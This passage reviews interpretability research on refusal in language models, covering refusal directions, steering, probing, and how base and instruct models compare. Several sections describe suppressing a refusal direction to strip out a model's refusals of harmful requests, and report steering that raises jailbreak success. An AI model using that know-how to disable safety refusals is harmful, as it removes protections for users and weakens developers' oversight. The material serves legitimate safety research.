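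Several refusal directions came close to this condition and still had clearly more effect than random ones. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last, but intervening on several together had a larger effect than intervening on one. Text optimised for the purpose could also move the activations along one of the new directions, but this does not establish whether ordinary prompts do so to any important extent.

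This is good evidence against the claim that only one direction affects refusal, but weaker evidence about how many refusal mechanisms a model has, because the search trained every direction towards the same example refusals and answers. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Refusals for different reasons

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of refusals. Their 11 categories included harmful requests, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake. They computed a difference in means for each category in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat.

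In the Gemma model, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions are distinct but related. However, ten of the categories used the same pool of harmless prompts, which by itself makes their directions more similar. If two refusal means and the harmless mean were mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length, subtracting the harmless mean from each refusal mean would give two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5. These similarities alone are therefore not evidence of a shared refusal component.

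The steering experiments are more informative. They used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. In Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on harmful prompts and 93–100% on harmless ones. Accuracy stayed near 50% because new mistakes on harmless prompts offset the gains on harmful ones.

At these strengths, the rates are close to their maximum, which could hide differences between directions. At lower strengths, directions from the non-safety categories raised refusals more gradually, but with a similar trade-off between right and wrong refusals. The exception was the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen, which left both rates at about 50%, where they had started.

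The directions differed most in the wording of the refusal. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it was not human. The direction from incomplete questions led to brief expressions of confusion. The directions from harmful requests led to moral judgements or warnings about safety and the law.

The suppression results are harder to interpret. Joad and colleagues write that suppressing a safety direction largely removed safety refusals, while refusal rates for the non-safety categories remained at about 30% to 50%. But in their pooled test on harmful prompts that the models had refused, suppressing the same direction changed only 2% to 14% of the refusals, depending on the model. Suppressing a direction from a mixture of all 11 categories had a much broader effect, which suggests that the categories share a component.

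### How one direction can control several components

The formula for a small push explains how both findings can be true. Suppose that refusal depends on a single total, *u* · *x*, and that *u* gives equal weight to five entries of the activation:

*u* = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) / √5

One entry might respond to violence, another to missing information and a third to requests for legal advice. Each entry's axis has a cosine of about 0.45 with *u*, so a push of 10 along any of them raises the total by about 4.5, compared with 10 for the same push along *u*. Any combination of the five axes with non-negative weights also raises the total, so the model has a five-dimensional refusal cone even though its final decision depends on one number.

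In this example, steering along *u* controls refusal by pushing the total past the refusal threshold, regardless of which component would normally do so. Suppressing one axis may have little effect because the other four still contribute. The components can be independent of each other and still affect the same decision.

Joad and colleagues found such an arrangement using sparse autoencoders. A core set of refusal features was active across many categories, and a larger set was specific to one or a few. Adding the average of ten refusal features increased both correct and mistaken refusals, much as adding the original directions had, while random features had weaker and less regular effects. The different directions may therefore be different mixtures of shared and specific features, with the shared features controlling whether the model refuses and the specific ones affecting how it explains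 the refusal.

### Readable signals that do not control refusal

In Codestral-Mamba-7B, a model for writing code, activations are much more useful for detecting harmful prompts than for steering the model. Bosco and Srinivasan probed what each of its 64 layers adds to the residual stream. The best probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, the average over all layers was 0.98, and 61 layers scored above 0.95. A detector built on these activations flagged every harmful jailbreak prompt they tried.

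Amplifying the refusal direction did not make the model refuse at any strength tested, in either of the two sets of layers. Weak amplification left the output unchanged, and stronger amplification made it incoherent.

Bosco and Srinivasan's explanation is that Codestral-Mamba had only light safety training and rarely refuses harmful requests anyway. The model can represent the difference between harmful and harmless prompts without having learned to refuse the harmful ones. This is plausible, but they tested only the difference-in-means direction. A search like Wollschläger and colleagues' might find another direction that produces refusals, since the model can presumably write them. Repeating the experiment after giving the same model more safety training would test the explanation directly.

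Falcon-Mamba contains a readable signal of harmfulness that it does not need in order to refuse harmful requests. At each layer, the step size sets how much of the current token enters the model's memory. On prompts matched for wording and structure, a probe of the step size detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.54 for a classifier that used only surface features. Bosco and Srinivasan then replaced the step size with a constant average, which removed all its information about the prompt. In a small test, the model still refused 23 of 24 harmful prompts, compared with 22 before the change. Harmfulness also remained perfectly readable from the layer's output, so the model must have other routes for the same information.

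A third comparison tested two directions from the same model, the harm probe's weights and the difference in means. The probe's weights separated prompts well, but adding them to the activations did not control refusal. Adding the difference in means did, so a direction that classifies prompts better does not necessarily steer the model better.

### When separation predicts steering success

Separation can still be a useful guide when the model already shows the behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each data set consisted of questions with two possible answers, one of which matched the behaviour. The steering vector was the average difference between activations with the matching answer and those with the other answer, read at layer 13. They measured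 the effect on each test question as

Δ*m* = (logit of matching answer − logit of other answer) with steering − the same difference without steering

A logit is the score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. If Δ*m* is negative, steering has moved the model away from the intended answer.

Steering had the intended effect on average, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. If the effects followed a bell curve, a share of one third would mean that the average effect was only 0.43 standard deviations above zero. The average is therefore a poor guide to how steering will affect a particular prompt.

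Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would respond well to steering. The first was the separation between the activations for the two answers along the steering direction, measured by *d*′. The activations formed tight, separate groups for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and overlapped for the hardest. The second was agreement between examples, which Braun and colleagues measured as the cosine between each example's activation difference and the steering vector. When the differences point in many directions, their average may describe few of the examples well.

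The researchers tried seven prompt formats, with and without instructions, worked examples and an answer already filled in. No format clearly performed best, although steering vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 between formats. This resembles Joad and colleagues' result that quite different directions can have similar effects on refusal.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same experiments, concludes that steering fails when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Steering may instead fail because the training examples do not isolate the behaviour consistently, a possibility Braun and colleagues also mention. Either problem would produce poor separation. The experiments cover only one model and short multiple-choice answers, so they do not show that *d*′ would predict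 steering success in longer conversations.

This result is also consistent with the one from Codestral-Mamba. Llama-2-7B-Chat could already give either answer to each question, so steering only had to make one of them more likely. Codestral-Mamba rarely refused, and clear separation between the prompts was not enough to make it do so.

### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering can be effective but unusable if it is applied to every prompt. When Bosco and Srinivasan added the refusal direction to Falcon-Mamba on every prompt, the model refused 86% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful, up from 12%. When they steered only the prompts that the probe flagged as harmful, the rate stayed at 12%. This test is limited because those prompts came from the probe's training distribution. On a harder set, the combined system refused 46.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 32.5% for the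 unsteered model. It did no better than a rule that returned a fixed refusal whenever the probe flagged a prompt.

Suppressing refusal directions can also affect truthfulness. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing the difference-in-means direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in all seven models they tested. Gemma 2 2B's score fell from 55.8 to 47.8 and Qwen 2.5 14B's from 70.8 to 63.3. The losses were 40% smaller on average when they instead suppressed directions from their own search, which penalised changes to harmless responses. Part of the loss therefore came from other information mixed into the difference-in-means direction.

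Conversely, steering for another behaviour can affect a model's safety. In experiments across several model families and sizes, steering towards various behaviours raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the steering vectors and the refusal direction. For example, if a vector for some other trait has a cosine of −0.2 with the refusal direction, moving an activation 20 units along that vector also moves it 4 units away from refusal. Testing only the intended trait would miss this change, so developers who steer a deployed model also need to measure its refusals of harmful and harmless requests.

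## Base and instruct models compared on the same test

Like Codestral-Mamba, base models may have a readable signal of harmfulness that they have not learned to act on. To check, researchers run the same test on a base model and its instruct version. The two usually score about the same on harmfulness probes, but differ more in how strongly their layers favour the opening words of a refusal.

### Classifiers on base and chat models

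An early comparison of this kind is *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* by Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. They fitted two simple classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to the last token's activation in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In both base and chat models, accuracy was close to chance before the first layer, approached 80% after one layer and exceeded 95% after a few more. They concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pre-training rather than alignment.

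The accuracy figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. The harmful prompts came from three published benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source. One of the study's controls shows that this is plausible. Zhou and colleagues labelled the 250 harmless prompts from GPT-4 as one class and the 250 from Claude as the other. The classifiers told them apart with about 95% accuracy, averaged over layers, even though the topics were very similar. Claude's prompts were longer (13.9 tokens on average, against 9.8), but the researchers could not tell whether length explained the result.

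They also took the classifiers' poor accuracy before the first layer as evidence that they were not overfitting. But the last token's activation there depends only on that token, so it contains almost nothing about the request or where it came from.

Two other results from the study did differ between base and chat models. The first came from t-SNE, which maps activations to two dimensions without using the labels. In most chat models, harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups after eight or nine layers, but in base models they did not separate well. Harmfulness may therefore account for more of the variation between activations after post-training, a change that would not show up in the accuracy of a classifier that already scores near 100% on the base model.

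For the second result, Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to a middle layer to see which words score highest there. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the top-scoring words expressed agreement for harmless prompts and refusal or warning for harmful ones. In the base model, the top-scoring words were of the same kind, such as "answer", for both types of prompt.

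### The refusal writing score

Weng and colleagues quantified this second kind of observation. They compared 18 base–instruct pairs from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their prompts came from JailbreakBench, which matches each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar sentence structure. This removes much of the difference in form and source that Zhou and colleagues' classifiers could have used.

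Each layer adds its attention update first and its MLP update second, and Weng and colleagues measure two quantities for each.

**Harmfulness decodability** is the AUROC of a linear probe given only one of these updates as input. Weng and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 70 pairs of requests, tested it on the other 30, and averaged the AUROCs over layers.

**Refusal evidence** measures which words the model favours at a given point in the network. Weng and colleagues take the residual stream *h* at that point and apply the model's final normalisation and output weights, which gives a score *z* for every token. They then compare a set *R* of eight refusal tokens, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", with a set *C* of eight compliance tokens, such as "Sure" and "Here":

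RES(*h*) = log Σ exp(*z*ᵣ) − log Σ exp(*z*꜀)

The first sum runs over *R* and the second over *C*. The result is the logarithm of the ratio of the refusal tokens' total probability to that of the compliance tokens.

**The refusal writing score** of an update is the change in refusal evidence when the model adds it:

RWS = RES(after the update) − RES(before the update)

Suppose that, on a harmful prompt, the refusal tokens are twice as likely as the compliance tokens before an MLP update and eight times as likely after it. The score is log 8 − log 2, or about 1.39. If the update has the same effect on harmless prompts, it makes the model more inclined to refuse everything. Weng and colleagues therefore subtract the average score on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones:

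ΔRWS = mean RWS on harmful prompts − mean RWS on harmless prompts

The sum of ΔRWS over all layers is a module's net writing.

Each score is the difference between one state and the next, so the intermediate states cancel when we add up all the updates. If every prompt ends with the same token, the starting state is the same too. The net writing of attention and the MLPs together then equals the final gap in refusal evidence between harmful and harmless prompts. An increase in this total after post-training mostly reflects the familiar fact that instruct models are more likely to refuse harmful requests. The new information is how the total divides between modules and layers.

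### What changed in the 18 pairs

Post-training did not systematically make harmfulness easier to decode from either attention or MLP updates. Attention updates had a higher average AUROC than MLP updates in all 36 models. Adding the attention updates also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the residual stream, especially in early layers, while adding the MLP updates made almost no difference. The gap between attention and MLP updates widened after post-training, mainly because decodability fell for the MLP updates. With only 60 test prompts, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the test could miss a small gain in any one base-instruct pair, but it would probably have detected a large gain across the 18 pairs.

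Refusal writing changed much more. The MLPs' net writing rose in all 18 pairs, while attention's rose in 12. In every instruct model, the MLPs wrote more than attention did.

| Measure | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of layers (median) | 23.01% | 63.86% |
| MLP specificity | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Attention specificity | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Negative writing divided by positive writing, MLP | 0.78 | 0.32 |
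| Negative writing divided by positive writing, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |

In the base models, the last quarter of the network produced 23.01% of the positive writing, close to the 25% that an even spread over layers would give. In the instruct models, it produced nearly two thirds. The instruct models' MLP contributions also cancelled each other less than in the base models, but attention still reduced refusal evidence more than it increased it.

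Specificity compares a module's positive writing for the refusal and compliance tokens with its positive writing for 16 pairs of control sets of the same sizes. The controls were random tokens, half of them matched for the size of their output weights. A value near 1 means the module favours refusal tokens no more than random ones, which was roughly true of the base models' MLPs. Few random tokens are likely to start an answer, so neutral opening words would be a closer control.

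The choice of refusal tokens had little effect on the results. Weng and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on three model pairs with three other token sets. They built two of these sets by counting which tokens distinguished each model's own refusals from its other answers. MLP net writing was higher in the instruct model in all 12 combinations of model pair and token set, and it exceeded attention's net writing in 11.

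The late-layer result needs more caution, because the output weights are fitted to activations from the last layer. A middle layer could determine that the model will refuse but represent this in a form that these weights do not pick up, and the late MLPs might then only translate it into words. Refusal writing therefore measures when refusal words become likely, which may be later than when the refusal is determined.

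Interventions on the instruct models support a link between attention and the MLPs. Weng and colleagues inserted attention updates from a harmful prompt while the model processed the paired harmless prompt. Gemma-4-12B then refused 58 of 100 harmless prompts, up from 14. When they also reset the later MLP updates to their original values, refusals fell to 16, so the MLPs passed on most of the effect in this model.

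In Qwen3.5-9B, resetting the MLPs removed only 11% to 19% of the effect on refusal evidence. In the three other models where the comparison was possible, resetting the MLPs removed more of the effect than resetting attention at the same later layers. Resetting randomly chosen later MLPs also removed 30% to 84% of the effect, so the route does not depend on a few particular layers. Weng and colleagues did not run these interventions on base models, so the results do not show whether post-training created the route or strengthened an existing one.

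### Reasoning models

Weng and colleagues measured both quantities before, during and after the chain of thought in six Qwen models that can write out their reasoning. Probes detected harmfulness better than chance at every position, but their AUROC fell when the reasoning began and recovered just before the visible answer.

The MLP layers wrote only weakly to the refusal direction a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then much more strongly at the start of the answer, where the median was 16.76. With reasoning switched off, the median at the same point was 13.94, so the jump does not require written reasoning.

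Weng and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise harm but delay writing a refusal. However, the measure uses tokens that typically open an answer. In the middle of a chain of thought, the next word is rarely "Sorry" or "Sure", even if the model has already decided to refuse. The alternative token sets have the same weakness because they come from the openings of visible answers. A low score during reasoning therefore does not show when the model decides to refuse. A better test would stop the reasoning at several points, make the model answer immediately, and measure how often it refuses.

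### Different prompt formats

In their main comparison, Weng and colleagues used chat templates only for the instruct models. Without a template, a base model may extend the request instead of answering it, so neither refusal nor compliance tokens are likely to come next. Low refusal writing at that position is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do in a dialogue.

Base models refuse some harmful requests when the prompt resembles a conversation. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that three base models refused an average of 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The chat versions of the same models refused 90% and 3%. Gemma 2 9B's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given the official chat template, so the researchers had to alter the template.

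The discussion of their post includes an even clearer example of the effect of format. Pythia-12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text, refused 13% of harmful requests with a minimal dialogue format. When the prompt also included an introduction describing a helpful, polite assistant, the model refused all of them, though often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Without any training, this change to the prompt raised the refusal rate by more than the average gap between Kissane and colleagues' base and chat models.

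*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found refusals before post-training, at rates of 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B. It traced these refusals to less than 1% of the neurons in the MLPs, so MLPs can contribute to refusal in base models too. The search left out attention, so it cannot show whether attention matters as much. The refusal mechanism after post-training may also differ from the one before it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured a cosine of only 0.155 between the refusal direction in the Olmo 3 instruct model and its counterpart in the base model.

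Weng and colleagues gave the base and instruct models in each of six pairs exactly the same tokens, to separate the effects of training from those of format. The text labelled the request as coming from a user and ended with "Assistant response:", and they took the measurement at the final colon.

| Pair | MLP net writing, base → instruct | Share in last quarter, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.11 → 6.17 | 25% → 23% |
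| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.89 → 14.65 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.66 → 1.06 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.67 → 4.68 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.99 → 5.58 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.72 → 7.83 | 20% → 15% |

Net writing rose in all six pairs, which is good evidence that format does not explain the whole increase. The increase varied widely, and in Qwen3.5-9B it was only 0.4, equivalent to multiplying the ratio of refusal to compliance tokens by about 1.5.

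The shift towards late layers largely disappeared. The share in the last quarter of layers rose in only two pairs, and the median rose from 29% to 33%, compared with 23% to 64% in the main comparison. Much of the shift in the main comparison therefore seems to depend on the chat template.

Using identical plain text for both models takes the instruct model out of the format it was trained on. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MLP net writing was 12.3 with the chat template but 6.2 with plain text. The plain-text comparison may therefore understate how strongly the instruct model favours refusal in normal use. Running both models in both formats would separate the effect of training from that of the template.

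The six-pair check also covered only refusal writing, so the finding that decodability did not rise still depends on comparing base and instruct models in different formats and at different positions. Weng and colleagues read the base models at the request's last token, where Zhao and colleagues had found that requests grouped more clearly by harmfulness, but read the instruct models at the end of the template. This may have favoured the base models and hidden a gain from post-training.

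### What separates a base model from its instruct version

Even with identical inputs, the comparison measures the combined effect of everything developers did after pre-training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the largest models, two to develop reasoning and two to add the ability to answer without it. The developers trained the lightweight models mainly by distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger model's output scores. The three Qwen3 pairs in Weng and colleagues' sample, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, belong to this group. Their instruct models may therefore have learned to refuse from a larger model that already did so, and the paired comparison is not enough to attribute their refusals to instruction tuning.

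Qwen3's base models, like Olmo 3's, may have seen chat-style answers before post-training. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, Qwen3's pre-training data include synthetic text, and Alibaba scored 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. If the synthetic text contains refusals, comparing the base and instruct models will underestimate how much of the refusal behaviour comes from chat training. Such text cannot explain every refusal by a base model, since Kissane and colleagues found that LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of harmful requests even though its web data predate ChatGPT.

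The 18 pairs are also not fully independent, because they come from six model series and developers probably used similar data and methods within each series. The increase in all 18 is therefore strong evidence about these series, but weaker evidence about post-training in general.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by doing the post-training themselves. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained copies of three base models in three ways: on ordinary answers, on answers with written safety reasoning, and with ORPO, a form of preference tuning. The first two methods used the same prompts, 16,000 harmless and 4,000 related to safety. ORPO, which needs pairs of better and worse answers, used a different set of 11,179 prompts, so differences between it and the other methods may partly come from the data.

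The Gemma-2-9B base model refused 0.4% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. It refused 36.0% after training on ordinary answers, but only 0.8% after training on answers with reasoning. A comparison of base and instruct models could therefore show a large rise in mistaken refusals or almost none, depending on how developers wrote the training answers.

The three training methods also changed the models differently internally. In all three models, the refusal directions produced by training on ordinary answers and by ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction produced by training with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues also measured which part of each network had the strongest effect on refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was an attention head after training on ordinary answers but an MLP after training with reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs had the strongest effect under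 all three methods. The developers' choice of training method may therefore partly explain why MLPs dominated in Weng and colleagues' instruct models.

None of these designs isolates the effect of instruction tuning, because the training data mix ordinary instructions with examples of safe behaviour. Olmo 3's public checkpoints make it possible to compare training stages, and the direction for harmful requests changed most during supervised fine-tuning. However, a single stage can still teach both instruction following and refusal. A direct test would be to train one copy of a base model on harmless instructions alone and another on the same instructions plus refusals, then measure both with the same prompts.

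## Moving probes and directions between base and tuned models

Probes refit on each model can work equally well for a base model and its instruct version even if the two models represent a property along different directions. Transfer tests can detect this difference because they use a probe or direction from one model unchanged in the other. Forward transfer goes from the base model to the tuned one, and backward transfer goes from the tuned model to the base one. Either can test reading, by using a frozen probe to detect the property, or steering, by using a direction to change the model's behaviour.

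Such tests make sense because the tuned model starts from the base model's weights and so shares its coordinates, unlike a model with a different architecture. When Bosco and Srinivasan compared refusal directions across architectures, the unmapped directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.01, so they had to fit a map between the two activation spaces. After mapping, even a random direction could reach a cosine of 0.515 with the second model's refusal direction. They therefore recommend judging transfer by its effect on behaviour, which is sensible for base and instruct models too.

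### Truthfulness directions

Du and colleagues ran the most complete set of transfer tests, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used three versions of each model: the base model, an instruct version, and a version with only supervised fine-tuning. They computed truthfulness directions as the difference in means between simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They fitted each probe on five collections of statements and tested it on a sixth.

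The base probes worked about as well on the tuned models as the tuned models' own probes did. In the Llama family, the base probe ranged from 2.3 percentage points worse to 3.8 points better. On Mistral's instruct model, it ranged from 0.2 points worse to 4.7 points better. Du and colleagues left the supervised Mistral model out of this test because its results were close to chance.

On statements about cities, the probe trained on the Llama base model was 81% accurate on that model and 96% accurate on the instruct model. Post-training may have separated true and false statements more clearly along an existing direction, or it may have shifted the activations so that the probe's threshold classified them more accurately.

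The base directions also worked for steering. Du and colleagues asked the models whether each statement was true and added the direction to reverse the answer. With *P* for the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", they measured the effect on false statements as

intervention effect = (*P* after steering − *P* before) / (1 − *P* before)

The effect is the share of the possible increase in *P* that steering achieved. If *P* rises from −0.8 to 0.8, it has risen by 1.6 out of a possible 1.8, so the effect is 0.89. In every tuned model and collection, the base model's direction had an effect within 0.04 of that of the tuned model's own direction.

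This is good evidence that post-training barely changes the direction for simple factual truth. It is weaker evidence about deception, because none of the tests required a model to assert something it represented as false.

Du and colleagues also copied whole activations between models while the models judged statements. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned models, but those from the tuned models often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model cannot use.

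### Refusal directions

The results for refusal were quite different. Du and colleagues computed directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, choosing the most effective layer and token for each model. They added each direction while the models answered 100 other harmless prompts, and counted the replies that began with a stock refusal phrase. The table gives the results for the Llama family.

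| Model steered | No steering | Base direction | Supervised model's direction | Instruct model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | not tested | not tested |
| Supervised only | 1% | 85% | 100% | not tested |
| Instruct | 0% | 8% | 98% | 100% |

The base model's direction made the instruct model refuse only 8% of harmless prompts, while the instruct model's own direction made it refuse all of them. The base model's direction also transferred poorly in Gemma-2-9B, where it led to refusals on 9% of prompts, compared with 75% for the instruct model's own direction. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, the figures were 27% and 68%.

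Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, but their Qwen results only partly support this. Suppressing the base model's refusal direction in the Qwen instruct model lowered refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, nearly as low as the 4% reached by suppressing the instruct model's own direction. In Gemma and Llama, suppressing the base model's direction had little effect on the instruct model.

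The choice of token may also explain part of the low cosine between the base and instruct directions in Llama. Du and colleagues took the base direction from the fourth-last token of the prompt and the instruct direction from the last. In the plain format they used for the base model, the fourth-last token is probably the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by harmfulness. Even within a single model, Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine of only about 0.1. Token position cannot explain the results for Gemma and Qwen, where every direction came from the last token.

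### Which training stage changes the direction

Most of the change in Llama's refusal direction seems to have happened during supervised fine-tuning. The base direction had a very low cosine similarity with both tuned models' directions, and the supervised model's direction worked almost perfectly in the instruct model. However, the base direction worked well in the supervised model and badly in the instruct model, which on its own might suggest that the direction changed after supervised fine-tuning.

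Du and colleagues suggest that the 85% arises because the supervised model refuses more readily, so even a poorly aligned direction is enough. Suppose the base direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction that produces refusals. Adding 10 units of the base direction then moves the activations 2 units along the refusal direction. That is enough to make a model refuse if it needs 1.5 units, but not if it needs 5, even if the same direction controls refusal in both models. Repeating the test at several strengths would show whether the instruct model only needs a larger addition to refuse.

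They also suggest that preference tuning made the instruct model less likely to refuse, but the comparison cannot establish this because the supervised model, Tulu 3, is not an earlier stage of Llama's instruct model. The 98% is more striking because two groups trained the same base model on different data and still got nearly interchangeable directions for steering.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) avoids the problem of separate branches by following one model, Olmo 2 1B, through its released post-training stages. The base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, and every later version refused nearly all of them. The directions from the supervised model and all later versions were closely aligned, but refusals depended less on the direction in the supervised model than in later versions. The same was true in Llama, where suppressing each model's own direction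 lowered refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 79% in the supervised model and from 98% to 1% in the instruct model. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore set the direction, and later training may make refusal depend on it more. Labunets cautions that the stages differ in data and optimisation as well as in objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one stage.

Labunets also proposes a reason why training on refusals would produce a shared direction. Suppose a training example teaches the model to begin its answer with token *r*, such as "Sorry". At the last layer, the push that most directly makes this token more likely is

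push ∝ *w*ᵣ − Σ *p*ₖ*w*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the list of output weights for token *k* and *p*ₖ is the token's current probability. If every refusal begins with the same word, *w*ᵣ is the same for every harmful prompt, so the pushes point in similar directions.

To test this, Labunets took small training steps on the finished instruct model and measured how its activations changed. Training on a refusal moved the activations one way along the refusal direction, and training on other answers moved them the opposite way. The effect was clearest at layer 7, where the main axis of the changes had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. This result supports the explanation, but it is indirect evidence about the original training because the model already had a refusal direction before the test.

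### Backward transfer to base models

Kissane and colleagues tested backward transfer and reached a more favourable view of the base model. They had found that base models already refused 48% of harmful requests on average, and wanted to know whether chat tuning strengthened an existing mechanism or built a new one. They used 32 pairs of instructions to compute a direction in each base and chat model, then added both directions to the base model.

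When steered with either direction, the base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests, and their replies differed only slightly between the two. Both directions also made the base models refuse harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, suppressing the refusal direction nearly eliminated the refusals that the base models wrote without steering. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat tuning mostly reinforced an existing mechanism in these two models. The suppression result is better evidence for this than the steering result, because steering did not cause the refusals it removed.

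LLaMA 1 7B was the exception. Both directions could still make the base model refuse, but the base model's own direction often made it claim that it did not understand or could not help. Suppressing the direction did not stop the base model's refusals. In Vicuna, the chat version, suppressing Vicuna's own direction stopped refusals, but suppressing the base model's direction did not. Chat tuning may therefore have changed the refusal mechanism more in this model than in the others.

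One possible reason is that LLaMA 1's training data predate ChatGPT, while the Gemma and Qwen base models may have learned from text containing chatbot refusals. Kissane and colleagues note that LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model and sometimes just repeats the instruction, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from each chat model and measured its cosine similarity with the corresponding base model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The similarities were high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, as in the chat models. The researchers suggest that safety training repurposes an existing representation for refusal. The test shows that the base models separate the two kinds of instructions along this direction, but not that they use it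 to refuse.

### A weak precursor in Olmo 3

Reblitz-Richardson reached nearly the opposite conclusion for Olmo 3 7B. The study used harmful and harmless requests to compute a possible precursor of the refusal direction in the base model, then compared it with the instruct model's refusal direction at layer 16. Their cosine similarity was 0.155 (95% confidence interval 0.147 to 0.162). Random directions matched to the spread of the activations had cosines below 0.070 in 95% of cases, so the base model contains a precursor, but a weak one. It accounts for only about 2% of the refusal direction's squared length (the square of the cosine).

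Noise cannot explain the low value, because directions computed from separate halves of the 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts agreed almost perfectly in both models. Very large activation entries are also less of a concern in Olmo 3, where the largest accounts for only 1.4% of the variance, compared with 59% in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Reblitz-Richardson also checked whether the precursor was moving towards the refusal direction late in pre-training. Over 13 checkpoints, the precursor's cosine similarity with its final version rose from 0.93 to 1, while its cosine similarity with the instruct model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. The precursor was therefore stable by the end of pre-training but still nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction.

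By contrast, pre-training produced a three-dimensional subspace for moral content, and post-training largely preserved it. Supervised fine-tuning rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine similarity of 0.757 with the base version, and later stages barely moved it. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that models learn about morality in pre-training, but that post-training builds the refusal mechanism mostly from scratch.

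The contrast is suggestive, but the moral subspace uses activations averaged over the words of the text, while the refusal direction uses the chat-template token just before the model's reply. A base model may have rarely seen that token in training, so some of the change could come from learning the chat format. Measuring a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request in both models would give a fairer comparison.

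### How the refusal results can fit together

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Du and colleagues tested forward steering (base to tuned) and Kissane and colleagues tested backward steering (tuned to base), partly on the same two pairs of models. Base activations contain a signal that the tuned model's refusal direction can detect, and adding that direction can make some base models refuse. The direction computed from the base model is much less effective in the tuned model.

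As an invented example, suppose that in both models the first entry of an activation reflects harmfulness and the second produces refusals. Harmless requests are at (0, 0) in both. In the base model, harmful requests are at (10, 1), and the model refuses when the second entry exceeds 0.8. In the tuned model, harmful requests are at (1, 10), and the model refuses when the second entry exceeds 5.

The base direction is then (10, 1) and the tuned direction is (1, 10), with a cosine of about 0.2. Adding the base direction to a harmless request makes the base model refuse but not the tuned one, while adding the tuned direction makes both refuse. The tuned direction also separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model, by about 2 units. The cosine is low and the base direction fails to steer the tuned model, even though training has strengthened an existing mechanism.

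In this example, adding six times the base direction would make the tuned model refuse, but it would also change the first entry by 60, which might make the output incoherent. Kissane and colleagues adjusted the strength of their steering, whereas Du and colleagues added each direction once at its original length. This difference could explain part of the disagreement.

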